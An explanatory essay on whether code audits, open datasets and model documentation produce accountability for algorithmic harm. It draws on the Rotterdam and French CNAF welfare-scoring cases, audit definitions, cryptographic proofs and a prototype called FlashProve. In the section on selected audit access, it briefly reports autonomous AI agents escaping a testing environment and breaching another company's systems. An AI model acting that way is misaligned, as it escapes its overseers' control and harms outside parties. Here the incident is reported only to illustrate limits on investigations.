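# Open code audits, open datasets and public model documentation as routes to accountability for algorithmic harm

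## What code audits, open data and model documentation are meant to achieve

Governments and companies use algorithms to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or a visit from an inspector. When such a system treats someone wrongly, that person usually cannot see how it works and may not know that it exists. Three remedies recur in the debate. Outsiders could audit the code, they could inspect the data from which the system learned, or its makers could publish documentation of who built it, when and how. All three assume that openness leads to accountability, meaning that somebody will have to answer for what outsiders find.

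### One benefits check

In 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam investigated Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman living on welfare, for fraud after its risk-scoring algorithm flagged her. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The case took more than five months to close, and the investigators found no wrongdoing. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), which presents an investigation by the magazine WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, shows her entering her details into a reconstruction of the system.

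The reconstruction starts from an imaginary average recipient, who scores 0.3483 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having no plan for finding work raised Ceelie's score to 0.4174, and twenty years at the same address lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside central Rotterdam took it back above 0.4. Switching the gender from male to female brought it to 0.5123. Once she had added an adult son and a divorce she stood at 0.643, which the city counted as high risk. (The model works through branching questions, so the size of each step depends on what she had already entered. The jump for gender holds for her profile and not for women in general.)

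To contest her selection, Ceelie would have needed to know:

- whether an algorithm had selected her at all, or a person had;
- which facts about her it used, and whether they were right;
- how each fact moved her score, and what would have put her below the cut-off;
- how often the system is wrong, and whether it errs more often for people like her;
- who chose the variables and the cut-off, who opened the investigation, and which body could overrule them.

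Even the first item on that list can take years. A Rotterdam man whom the Pulitzer Center's story calls Oran fought a fraud accusation from 2018 to 2021, when he cleared his name and the city refunded €6,000. His records showed that the algorithm had not selected him, although his risk score was in the top 15 percent. Officials had decided to check a group of single men that included him, so an audit of the code could not have shown how he came under suspicion.

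European law now requires companies to explain some automated decisions. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarised its ruling in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile contract after an automated credit check. The company behind the check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. It also held that handing over an algorithm alone is not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, so disclosure that suits an expert auditor may not help the person affected understand the decision.

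### Harm, and who answers for it

Algorithmic harm is injury, loss or unfair treatment that comes from an automated system's output or from how people use it. Use matters in the Rotterdam case because, according to Annemarie de Rotte, director of the city's income department, human consultants always assessed the people the algorithm flagged and made the final decision on their benefits. The score determined who was questioned, but did not by itself cut anyone's benefits.

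*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of algorithmic harm: discrimination in what people receive and in how a system portrays them, services that work worse for some users, harm between individuals, and harm to social systems. Such harm can affect many people. In the United Kingdom, more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation for housing benefit fraud and error, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), and two-thirds of the claims that the government's algorithm flagged as high risk were legitimate. French welfare services also use risk factors to select people for checks, as AlgorithmWatch's *How French welfare services are creating ‘robo-debt’* describes.

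Sometimes the harm from an algorithm ends without anyone explaining it. Broussard (2023), in *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, describes Sujin Kim, a student whose graduate admission test scores were withheld under a "security hold" shortly before her application deadlines. Kim worked out for herself that face-matching software, not a person, had checked her identity photo. The testing company released the scores after a colleague's complaint spread on Twitter, but nobody told Kim what had happened. She still thought that her face had been out of frame, while Broussard suspected that the software was worse at recognising faces like hers.

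A standard definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be an official or a whole organisation, and a forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because that possibility separates an account from information that the actor volunteers. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen and many audit chambers, for example, can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but they usually cannot enforce them and depend on parliament to press the responsible minister.

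Transparency alone does not meet this definition. Bovens treats it as a prerequisite because it may give forums the information they need, but it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any specific forum. For example, a city could publish its scoring code without having to answer to anyone in particular.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) compares Bovens's definition of accountability with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, which includes the right to punish an agent for refusing to explain itself but not the right to punish it for what it did. A company that fully explains a discriminatory system has given its account under Lindberg's definition, but under Bovens's it may still be punished for the discrimination, which is closer to what injured people want. Lindberg also adds a useful requirement that there be a standard or measurable expectation,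 because without one nobody can evaluate the conduct.

The three proposals have several origins. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 1996 about eroding accountability in computerised societies, and Kacianka and Pretschner trace the prominence of "algorithmic accountability" to Nicholas Diakopoulos's work on how journalists might investigate algorithms. Audits have an older origin in field studies that government economists designed to detect racial discrimination in housing. Broussard counts Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* among the catalysts of the wider movement. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI auditing* that most companies do not disclose their products' training data, so researchers often examine open datasets, which anyone can download or search, and try to generalise from them. Documentation began as checklists. The one in Kanellopoulos (2018),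 *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, includes questions about data, variables, error rates and who is responsible if users are harmed. Datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models turned such questions into standard forms. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that transparency is not sufficient for accountability, in part because somebody has to understand what it reveals.

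### What there is to disclose

"Opening the algorithm" can mean releasing any of several different things. In a program built from hand-written rules, the source code, the human-readable instructions, contains the rules that decide a case. In a machine-learning system, the code mostly describes how the system learns, and the decision rule is in the model weights, the numbers the system derives from its training data. Engineers often keep the production configuration, the settings in force when the system runs on real people, outside the code. Records of who decided what, and when, are separate from the software.

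Rotterdam is a rare case in which outsiders obtained nearly all of this. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues (*Suspicion Machines Methodology*) spent almost two years making requests and negotiating with the city before they received the model. It consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of up to nine questions about a person and is built to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. The model uses 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance.

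| Part of the system | What it offered in Rotterdam | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The training procedure, and a script that tests whether some groups are over-represented among high scores | Whether anyone ran the script; the city confirmed that it had not used it |
| Training data | Real profiles of people whom the city had investigated before | How the model treats welfare recipients in general, whom these people do not represent |
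| Model weights | The score of any person, real or invented | Whether high scorers commit fraud more often |
| Production configuration | A high-risk cut-off at the top 10 percent of scores | How many people officials called in |
| Records | A handbook for data scientists and internal evaluations of performance | Accuracy for separate groups, such as women and men |

The weights made the most telling experiment possible. Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, turned everybody in one copy into a man and everybody in the other into a woman, left all else unchanged, and scored both. They were testing a condition known as controlled statistical parity:

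P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here d = 1 means that the model labels a person high risk, G is the group, and C stands for the person's other characteristics. If the two sides differ, group membership itself affects whether people are labeled high risk. The model gave women higher risk scores than men, and it also scored parents and young people as higher risk. The team could not compute whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men, because the city withheld the outcomes on privacy grounds.

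The cut-off shows why configuration needs separate attention. Braun and colleagues report that the city referred the top 10 percent of recipients for investigation, but also that it selected about 1,000 people a year on average. Ten percent of Rotterdam's 30,000 recipients would be 3,000. The city must have used some further rule or habit to choose who on the ranked list received a letter, and a reader would not find it in the code.

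The city did not intend to release the training data. It sent charts of each variable, but the journalists found real records, without names, in the file used to generate the charts. The most complete inspection of a welfare algorithm up to then therefore depended partly on a clerical error.

### Who looks, and how far in

Hartmann and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship with the developer. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines it, often a consulting company, which has some independence but also has a client to satisfy. In a third-party audit, the auditors have no contract with the developer and may be researchers, journalists, regulators, campaign groups or the people affected. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor with a contract as internal, even the "independent auditors" required under the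 Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. "External audit" is commonly used more loosely to mean an examination against a stated standard by people who neither built nor run the system. This definition includes paid contractors and doesn't specify who pays them.

An auditor's level of access is separate from its independence. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine internals such as code and weights. There are many levels of access in between. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that the value of deeper access depends on the task. For measuring unfairness between groups, more queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model.

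People also disagree about whether the material should go to everyone or to chosen auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for chosen auditors for the most capable AI companies. They argue that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so independent professionals should get deep, secure access to model internals, governance records and staff, and should publish conclusions others can rely on. They want the auditing to continue over time because a configuration change can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. The full report would go to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, while outsiders might see a summary or a redacted version. That could serve an insurer well, but a person in Ceelie's position would depend on the auditors having asked her question.

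In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who receives a discount on electricity bills. According to Civio (2025), the transparency group that brought the case, the court stressed that BOSCO decides automatically and gives no reasons, and that an error in it would have a "multiplier effect", denying thousands of people an entitlement. The government had objected on grounds of intellectual property and national security. The court accepted that release can carry risks but wanted them weighed case by case, and thought it just as plausible that independent scrutiny would expose weaknesses and get them fixed.

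BOSCO is public software that needs no protection from competitors, so the ruling does not easily apply to private firms. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see.

A weakness of selected access is that whoever grants it can also set its terms. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers then carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

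### An unsettled word

All of these exercises are called audits. Birhane and colleagues define an audit as any independent assessment of a specific target, against stated expectations, that aims at accountability. Brundage and colleagues hold that a worthwhile audit requires non-public information. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds requirements for formal access and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Broussard's definition also includes repairing the algorithm. A newspaper that tests a hiring tool from outside has therefore audited it under Birhane and colleagues' definition but not under the assurance framework's.

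The definition of "audit" matters because the public trusts the word. A company that commissions a narrow review on its own terms can announce that it has passed an audit, and few readers will know what kind. Using a weak or ill-defined audit to suggest that someone has held a system to account is called audit-washing. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example from privacy regulation. Google, which had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme, submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, covering a period in which several courts had ruled against it. Such assessments measure a firm against its own goals rather than an external standard. The German Marshall Fund recommends asking of every audit who conducted it, what they examined, why, and by which standards. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest have compromised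 audit results in other industries.

### From disclosure to consequence

The case for openness rests on five steps, each depending on the one before. Someone releases the code, data or documentation, and someone competent examines it. That person finds a fault, measured against a standard. Someone traces the fault to a responsible party, who then has to repair the system, compensate people, stop using it or pay a penalty. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a near equivalent from political theory, a passage by Johan Olsen in which accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards, and having the capability to sanction.

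Accountability can fail at any step. New York City set up a task force of respected experts to oversee its algorithms, but one member, Albert Fox Cahn, later wrote that the city gave them no details of how even the simplest systems worked. In Los Angeles, campaigners won a review of PredPol, a crime-prediction program, but their leader recalls that the police inspector general declared it too complicated to audit. Broussard suspects that the office did not know how to audit it. In Rotterdam, responsibility is hard to assign because the consulting firm Accenture first developed the model, the city took it over in 2018, and social workers supplied some of the judgements used as input.

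Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published an 89-page report that sharply criticized the company. The German Marshall Fund credits the auditors with real independence, but nothing obliged Facebook to act on their findings, and its chief operating officer said that it would not make every change they called for.

Even when a consequence follows, its cause can be hard to identify. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam discontinued its algorithm in 2023 after the journalists' exposé. But the city had already paused it in 2021, after a critical report by the Rotterdam Court of Audit, a public body with its own access.

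The chain leaves out two shortcuts. An outsider with black-box access can reach a finding without any disclosure. Openness may also improve conduct in advance, if officials take more care when they expect others to read what they publish. The Spanish court relied partly on that hope, but such an effect is much harder to observe than a published finding.

Each kind of evidence bears on only some of the links. Theoretical arguments show the limits of what inspecting code could establish. Readings of released code and open datasets show whether inspection produces findings. Tests from outside show how much auditors can find without disclosure and what deeper access adds. Surveys of documentation and checks on legal compliance measure disclosure itself. The only good evidence on attribution and consequence is what companies and agencies did after a finding became public.

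## Theoretical arguments about what disclosed code can prove

Source code describes exactly what a program does, so it seems natural that anybody who can read it can find out how the program treats people. As a route to accountability, publishing code depends on five premises:

- the published code is the code that decided the cases in question;
- a competent reader can work out from it how the program behaves;
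- if the program harms people, the cause lies in the code;
- someone who finds the cause can get it corrected or punished;
- publication does less damage than it prevents.

Reading the code can quickly settle most questions about a short handwritten rule, such as one that refuses everybody under 21. It becomes less reliable as programs grow, learn from data and change. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Kroll, Huey and colleagues make the best-known case against relying on disclosed code. They argue that disclosing source code is often not sufficient to show that a process is fair, because code is hard to analyse, and often not necessary, because computer science techniques can establish some facts about a program that stays secret.

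### What a reader can work out

Computer scientists examine programs by reading the code without running it (static analysis) or by running it and looking at the results (dynamic testing).

Careful readers can miss even simple mistakes. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error in open-source software. The error passed the project's own review and remained for two years in code that anyone could read. Commercial tools for finding that class of error also missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they were designed to detect. A line of code can also have a radically different meaning under another version of a software library, as Kroll and colleagues point out, so a reader who has only the program's own text may draw the wrong conclusion.

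Running the program avoids some of these problems but covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Rotterdam's welfare model used 315 variables. If each could take only two values, there would be more than 10⁹⁴ possible profiles. Testers can reduce the work by also reading the code. If they can show from the code that the program treats a whole class of people alike, they need to test only one member of that class.

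Better tools will find more errors, but they face a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice proved in 1953, states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever refuse an applicant. If one existed, it could be used to find out whether any program P ever finishes. One could write a new program that runs P and then refuses an applicant. The new program would refuse someone if and only if P finishes, so checking it for refusals would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

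The theorem rules out a universal checker, but an analyst may still be able to prove something about a particular program. Researchers have proved properties of entire operating systems. Rotterdam's model is a fixed set of short decision trees, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could work out its behaviour completely, but the number of profiles is an obstacle.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that developers should design systems for later review, for example by using programming languages that make the mistake behind the Heartbleed bug impossible. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. On that view, an agency can't excuse itself by citing its software's complexity, because it chose to use software that nobody could check.

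### When reading code helps

In *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, Rieke, Bogen and Robinson surveyed attempts to examine automated systems. They concluded that reading code tends to be useful when reviewers have a specific question about a program in a regulated field and a set standard for judging that program.

The Volkswagen scandal met both conditions. American regulators knew from real-world tests that the company's diesel cars emitted illegal amounts of nitrogen oxides, but they could not show that this was intentional. Researchers pieced the software together, partly from car hobbyists' forums, and found a section that gave strong evidence of deliberate cheating, which helped to settle who was to blame.

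Security reviews also start from a definite question, such as whether someone could steal votes. Three Princeton researchers examined the software of a widely used Diebold voting machine and found that someone with access to certain machines could do so with little risk of detection. A reviewer can tell that this is a fault without election data.

When the predictive policing company CivicScape released its model, critics said that the code was too generic to evaluate without the police departments' data, and that it could not show how officers acted on the predictions. Rieke and colleagues observe that much of the most successful scrutiny they found was fairly non-technical, relying on interviews, documents and simple comparisons of a system's inputs and outputs.

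### Harm that starts in the records

A program can also do harm when its code contains no mistake. Suppose a benefits agency deals with two groups of 10,000 people, and 2 percent of each group commit fraud. In the past, officials checked a random 20 percent of group A and a random 10 percent of group B, and every check of a fraudster uncovered the fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
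| People committing fraud | 200 | 200 |
| People checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded fraud cases | 40 | 20 |
| Recorded cases as a share of the group | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Honest people checked | 1,960 | 980 |

The agency then trains a model to predict recorded fraud and treats everybody without a record as honest. The model will rate members of group A as twice as risky, although the groups are equally honest. It has learned the records correctly, but the records mix two things together:

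recorded fraud rate = true fraud rate × share of people checked

The share of people with a recorded fraud case is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 in group A and 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 in group B. A second agency might check 10 percent of both groups, where 4 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B really did commit fraud. It would also have 40 cases on file for group A and 20 for group B. The two agencies could use identical code and train identical models, but only the second agency's model would correctly predict more fraud in group A than in group B.

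An alert reader of the code might notice that it counts unchecked people as honest, but would need the agency's inspection records to find out how many people officials had checked in each group. If the agency trained the model only on people it had checked, the difference would disappear, because 40 out of 2,000 and 20 out of 1,000 are both 2 percent. Rotterdam did train on people it had investigated, though such an unrepresentative group could distort the model in another way.

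If the agency divides its next 3,000 checks in proportion to the risk scores, group A again gets 2,000 and group B 1,000, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones. If it instead checks the people with the highest scores, all 3,000 checks may fall on group A, in which case officials would record 60 cases there and none in group B.

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes the same loop in policing. Police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime will register more crime there, and the figures then justify sending more police. Rieke and colleagues report a test of this kind on drug arrests in Oakland, California. The researchers pointed out that predictive policing systems learn from police records, which do not represent all crime.

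European law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without good justification, whether or not anyone intended it. But Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the victim must first show the disproportionate effect, and a customer refused by a bank's website cannot see how many others it refused. A table of results by group would help that customer more than the source code would.

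### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, presents ten limitations of transparency. Several concern power. Even if a reader finds a fault, disclosure may change nothing if nobody can make the organisation respond. Disclosure can also hurt the people it exposes, and an organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. Other limitations concern knowledge. People may see the parts of a system without understanding how they work together, and what they learn may soon be out of date if the system keeps changing.

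*Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience to examine them. A welfare recipient given the code is not such an audience, but a journalist or a legal aid office with a programmer might be.

These arguments can also support publication, because an agency can't know in advance who will turn out to be a capable critic. The American Freedom of Information Act reflects this idea by opening government records to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on transparency law, criticises Kroll and colleagues on these grounds. It argues that their version of accountability is satisfied once the people affected have enough assurance that officials followed the rules, and that it gives the public no part in deciding what the rules should be. Proof that the agency applied one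 rule to everybody may satisfy someone who mainly fears favouritism, but someone who thinks the rule itself is unjust needs to see it.

### Objections to publication, and replies

Tax authorities check returns for signs that often accompany evasion. If evaders knew the signs, they could avoid them. Kroll and colleagues therefore accept that some rules need to stay secret. This objection to disclosure matters less when people cannot easily change the factors a program uses. Rotterdam's recipients could not change their age, and few would move house to lower a risk score. An agency can also choose some cases at random, so that nobody who knows the rule can be certain of escaping a check. Courts do not always accept the objection. Rieke and colleagues describe how a Californian trucking company asked for the source code of a federal safety-rating algorithm. The agency argued that releasing it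 could help people get round the law, but the judge ordered the agency to hand it over.

Trade secrecy is harder to answer, because a company that paid to develop a scoring formula has a legitimate interest in keeping it from competitors. But Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that American courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. The Knight Institute essay explains that the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and covers only records that an agency controls, which often leaves out licensed software. It cites a study of 157 uses of AI in federal agencies, which found that nearly half came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them.

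Governments can respond to trade-secret objections by making openness a condition of their contracts, as the essay recommends. Companies can also show their secrets to a court or regulator without publishing them. With machine learning, publishing the code may give away less than companies fear, because much of the commercial value is in the weights and the data. But the decision rule is there too, so the code that is easiest to release is also the least informative. Some companies want to protect even descriptions of their data. xAI, for example, has sued on trade-secret grounds over a California disclosure law.

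The security objection to publishing code is that attackers can read it too. But secrecy does not remove flaws, and Kroll and colleagues mention back doors that went unnoticed for years in commercial security products despite expert review. The Heartbleed bug shows that errors in open code can also go unnoticed, even though anyone may look. Publication improves security only if competent people examine the code and the owner fixes the flaws they find. Letting reviewers examine the code first and publishing it after the repairs would address much of the objection.

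Privacy is a strong reason to withhold data about individuals, but a much weaker reason to withhold code, which rarely contains such data. Withholding data for privacy can also prevent the test that would reveal harm, as it did when Rotterdam withheld the outcomes of its investigations. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) describes one intermediate solution, a logging system for official requests for personal data. Auditors can read every request, each person can read the requests that concern them, and the public gets statistics that it can check against an artificial dataset.

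### Proving which program ran

Someone who has read and understood the published code may still not know whether officials used it in their case. Many US jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before an election, but in many cases updated, uncertified versions have replaced the certified ones. People who read the recommendation code released by the social network X also can't be sure that X runs that code. Logs of what a program did are weak evidence by themselves, because someone with access can rewrite them.

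Disclosed code proves even less when a program uses random numbers. The US State Department holds an annual lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, and its software puts the applicants from each country in random order. According to Kroll and colleagues, the program appears to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can run it again and get the same list. An official could run it repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, and the result would still be consistent with the published code.

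The proposed solution begins with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The agency feeds a file and a secret key into a mathematical function and publishes the resulting short string. Nobody can recover the file from the string, and the agency cannot feasibly find a different file that matches it. If a court later demands the file, the agency hands it over with the key, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it produces the published string.

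An agency could still seal nonsense in the envelope, or refuse to open it. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines as methods by which one party proves to another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Before it decides any case, the agency publishes a commitment to its program.
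2. For each case, it publishes one commitment to the person's data and another to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision.
4. If somebody contests the decision, a court can order the agency to open the envelopes.

Anyone can then check that the agency used the same program in every case, and that it chose the program before it knew who would apply. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. For the visa lottery, they would also replace the computer's random numbers with numbers calculated from a single starting value. To produce that value, the department could combine a number drawn at a public ceremony with one it had committed to beforehand. It would still have to prove that it had not added invented applicants to the lottery, which is harder.

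The same method can prove some facts about a program's content, such as that a person's score would have been the same with the gender reversed. Rotterdam's model failed that test when the journalists ran it, so the city could not have produced a valid proof. But the agency in the fraud example could prove that it had applied one model to all 20,000 people in the same way, even though honest members of group A faced twice as many checks. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful, socially acceptable or good policy.

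Hicks raises two further problems. A proof can confirm that the output follows from the input, but not that the input was true. A judge who receives only a valid proof learns little more than "computer says yes", which gives the person affected nothing to argue with.

Hicks's main example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system. Its bugs could produce false shortfalls, and the Post Office made branch managers pay for these or had them prosecuted. British courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable unless someone showed otherwise, and the Post Office did not disclose its log of known errors. Branch managers established that Horizon was unreliable only after they sued as a group and forced more disclosure. A proof that Horizon had run exactly as written could have strengthened the cases against them, because the faults were in the code itself. Commitments would at least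 have preserved the program for a court to examine, if the court ordered the Post Office to open them.

### FlashProve

Proving that a particular large AI model produced a given output long required too much computation to be practical. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presented a way to verify a deep-learning model's output without exposing its parameters, which companies guard because they are costly to produce. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

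A company could send a customer's request to a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and an evaluator who tests a model from outside cannot confirm that the public gets the same one. To address both problems, FlashProve has the company publish a commitment to the model's weights, which can stay secret, and then supply a proof with each reply that the reply came from that model.

The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 21 seconds. Producing the proofs is the most demanding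 step, with an overhead of about 72 times normal computation across the test runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

At an overhead of 72 times, no company is likely to prove every reply, but an auditor might not need it to. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7 percent to the company's computation. The auditor would have to pick the replies after the company had sent them, since otherwise the company could use the right model only when it expected a check. Decision systems like Rotterdam's are also far smaller than Llama 4 Maverick, so their outputs should take much less computation to prove.

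Some uncertainty remains about the software. The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and the team does not promise that all three agree. The program that produces the system's proofs has not been formally verified. A fault in it should not make a sound checking program accept a false proof, but it could leak information that the proof should hide.

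A valid FlashProve proof does not show whether the model rates women as riskier than men, or whether it learned from records like those in the fraud example. Nor does it show whether the reply was accurate or what a bank or welfare office did with it. To detect unfair treatment, an auditor still has to compare the model's answers for many people. FlashProve can show that those answers came from the model the company serves to everyone else.

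## Public-sector code read by outsiders

Without proofs of this kind, outsiders who want to know how an agency treats people have to ask for its code and read whatever the agency releases. One of the best-documented attempts involves the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the French agency in charge of family and housing benefits. CNAF has scored recipients since 2010 to help decide whose files to check, and it now pays benefits to 13.8 million households.

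Lighthouse Reports' *France’s Digital Inquisition* describes Juliette, a single mother whose family gave her money in 2022 to visit her critically ill father. A few months after his death, an investigator from the agency knocked on her door and concluded that she owed thousands of euros, which would come out of her monthly benefits. Juliette did not know an algorithm had flagged her. Investigators in these cases may arrive unannounced, question neighbours, go through bank records and count toothbrushes to guess how many people live in a home.

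### Requests, refusals and partial releases

In 2021 Lighthouse Reports and Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch requested the source code under freedom-of-information law. CNAF sent it with the variables blacked out, so the journalists could not tell how the program scored people. They appealed, lost and put the investigation aside.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, then asked for every variable, its thresholds, its weight and the statistical uncertainty of that weight (La Quadrature du Net, 2022). CNAF objected that fraudsters who knew the criteria could put together files to get round them. The dispute went to CADA, the French commission on access to administrative documents, which in December 2022 backed the release of earlier versions of the program.

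La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* explains that the agency first sent a copy with almost all the variable names hidden. The group eventually obtained two old models, with six variable names still hidden in the 2010 model and three in the 2014 model. The newspaper Le Monde filed its own request in June 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, Le Monde received both old models with the names legible, and the current model with most names replaced by labels such as "variable_1". Ten names in the current model remained visible, possibly by mistake.

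La Quadrature published the code in November 2023, and Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports published their joint investigation in December. By then CNAF had been using a newer model for about four years, so the most detailed findings described a program the agency had already retired.

### How the program scores a household

CNAF's models use logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method. The 2014 model works as follows:

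1. It loads 33 facts about the household, such as the children's ages, the benefits it receives and the number of addresses it has had.
2. It gives each answer a coefficient between -0.81 and +0.89.
3. It adds the coefficients to get a raw score, which can lie anywhere from -12.89 to 9.83.
4. It converts the raw score to a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(-raw score))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A raw score of 0 gives a risk score of 0.5. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same event raises some households' risk scores more than others'. Adding 0.89 to a raw score of 0 lifts the risk score from 0.50 to 0.71, but adding it to a raw score of -4 lifts the risk score only from 0.02 to 0.04. This is why La Quadrature calls the system a "double penalty". A separation or a house move can push a family on minimum income over the threshold,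 but it barely changes the risk score of a well-off family that starts near zero.

The code does not contain the cut-off score, which presumably varies between the regional offices that carry out the checks. Lighthouse Reports used 0.6 as an approximation, because 89 percent of the people the model flagged scored at least that high. With that cut-off, a household at 0.52 is only 0.33 short in raw score, and the timing of its last email to the agency can make up the difference. In the 2014 model, a last email sent three or four months ago raises the score, while a more recent or older one lowers it.

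CNAF trained its models to find overpayments, most of which come from mistakes in people's declarations, though the scores are often described as predictions of fraud. The target is an overpayment of at least €600 that lasted at least six months. Lighthouse Reports took this to mean €600 a month, but CNAF later documented the threshold as €600 in total, or about €100 a month. In 2024, only 7 percent of the checks that began with a score ended in a finding of fraud.

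### What the two groups tested

Both groups had code they could run but no records of real recipients, so they had to invent households, and their methods differed.

La Quadrature made up five families with two dependent children each: a well-off family, a couple on the minimum wage, a single parent on the minimum wage, a couple on minimum income benefit, and a family with a disabled worker. It filled in some thirty variables for each family, varying only those related to work, income, benefits, marital status and disability. The well-off family scored far lower than the families on minimum income or disability benefit. The group warned that its scores are only indicative because they rest on many assumptions.

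Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde instead fixed a few traits and let everything else vary. For each profile they calculated the lowest possible raw score, a, and the highest, b, and then took the average height of the curve between them:

average risk score = [ln(1 + e^b) - ln(1 + e^a)] / (b - a)

A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who works while receiving disability benefit averaged 0.66, above the approximate cut-off. For comparison, the same formula gives 0.43 over the model's whole range. But the formula treats every raw score between a and b as equally common, which is not true of real households, and some combinations of traits may hardly exist. For example, having a child aged 12 to 18 raises the score and being over 34 lowers it, but parents of children that age are usually over 34. The averages therefore show whether a trait raises or lowers the score, but they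 are poor estimates of a typical disabled worker's score.

Both analyses found that the main traits that raised scores included low income, receiving benefits for poor households, a recent separation or other family change, and disability benefit combined with work. La Quadrature adds unemployment and spending a large share of income on rent. It also found that the 2014 model disadvantaged single parents without an explicit variable for them. One variable counted the total months a household's adults had worked in a year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent.

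Some independent evidence supports the simulations. Lighthouse Reports cites CNAF's own analysis of checks in 2015, in which single-parent families faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of recipients would suggest. Lepvraud's parliamentary question of March 2024, *Algorithme discriminatoire de la CAF*, put these families at 36 percent of checks and 16 percent of recipients, and asked the government what it would do for those affected. The question lapsed in June when her term ended.

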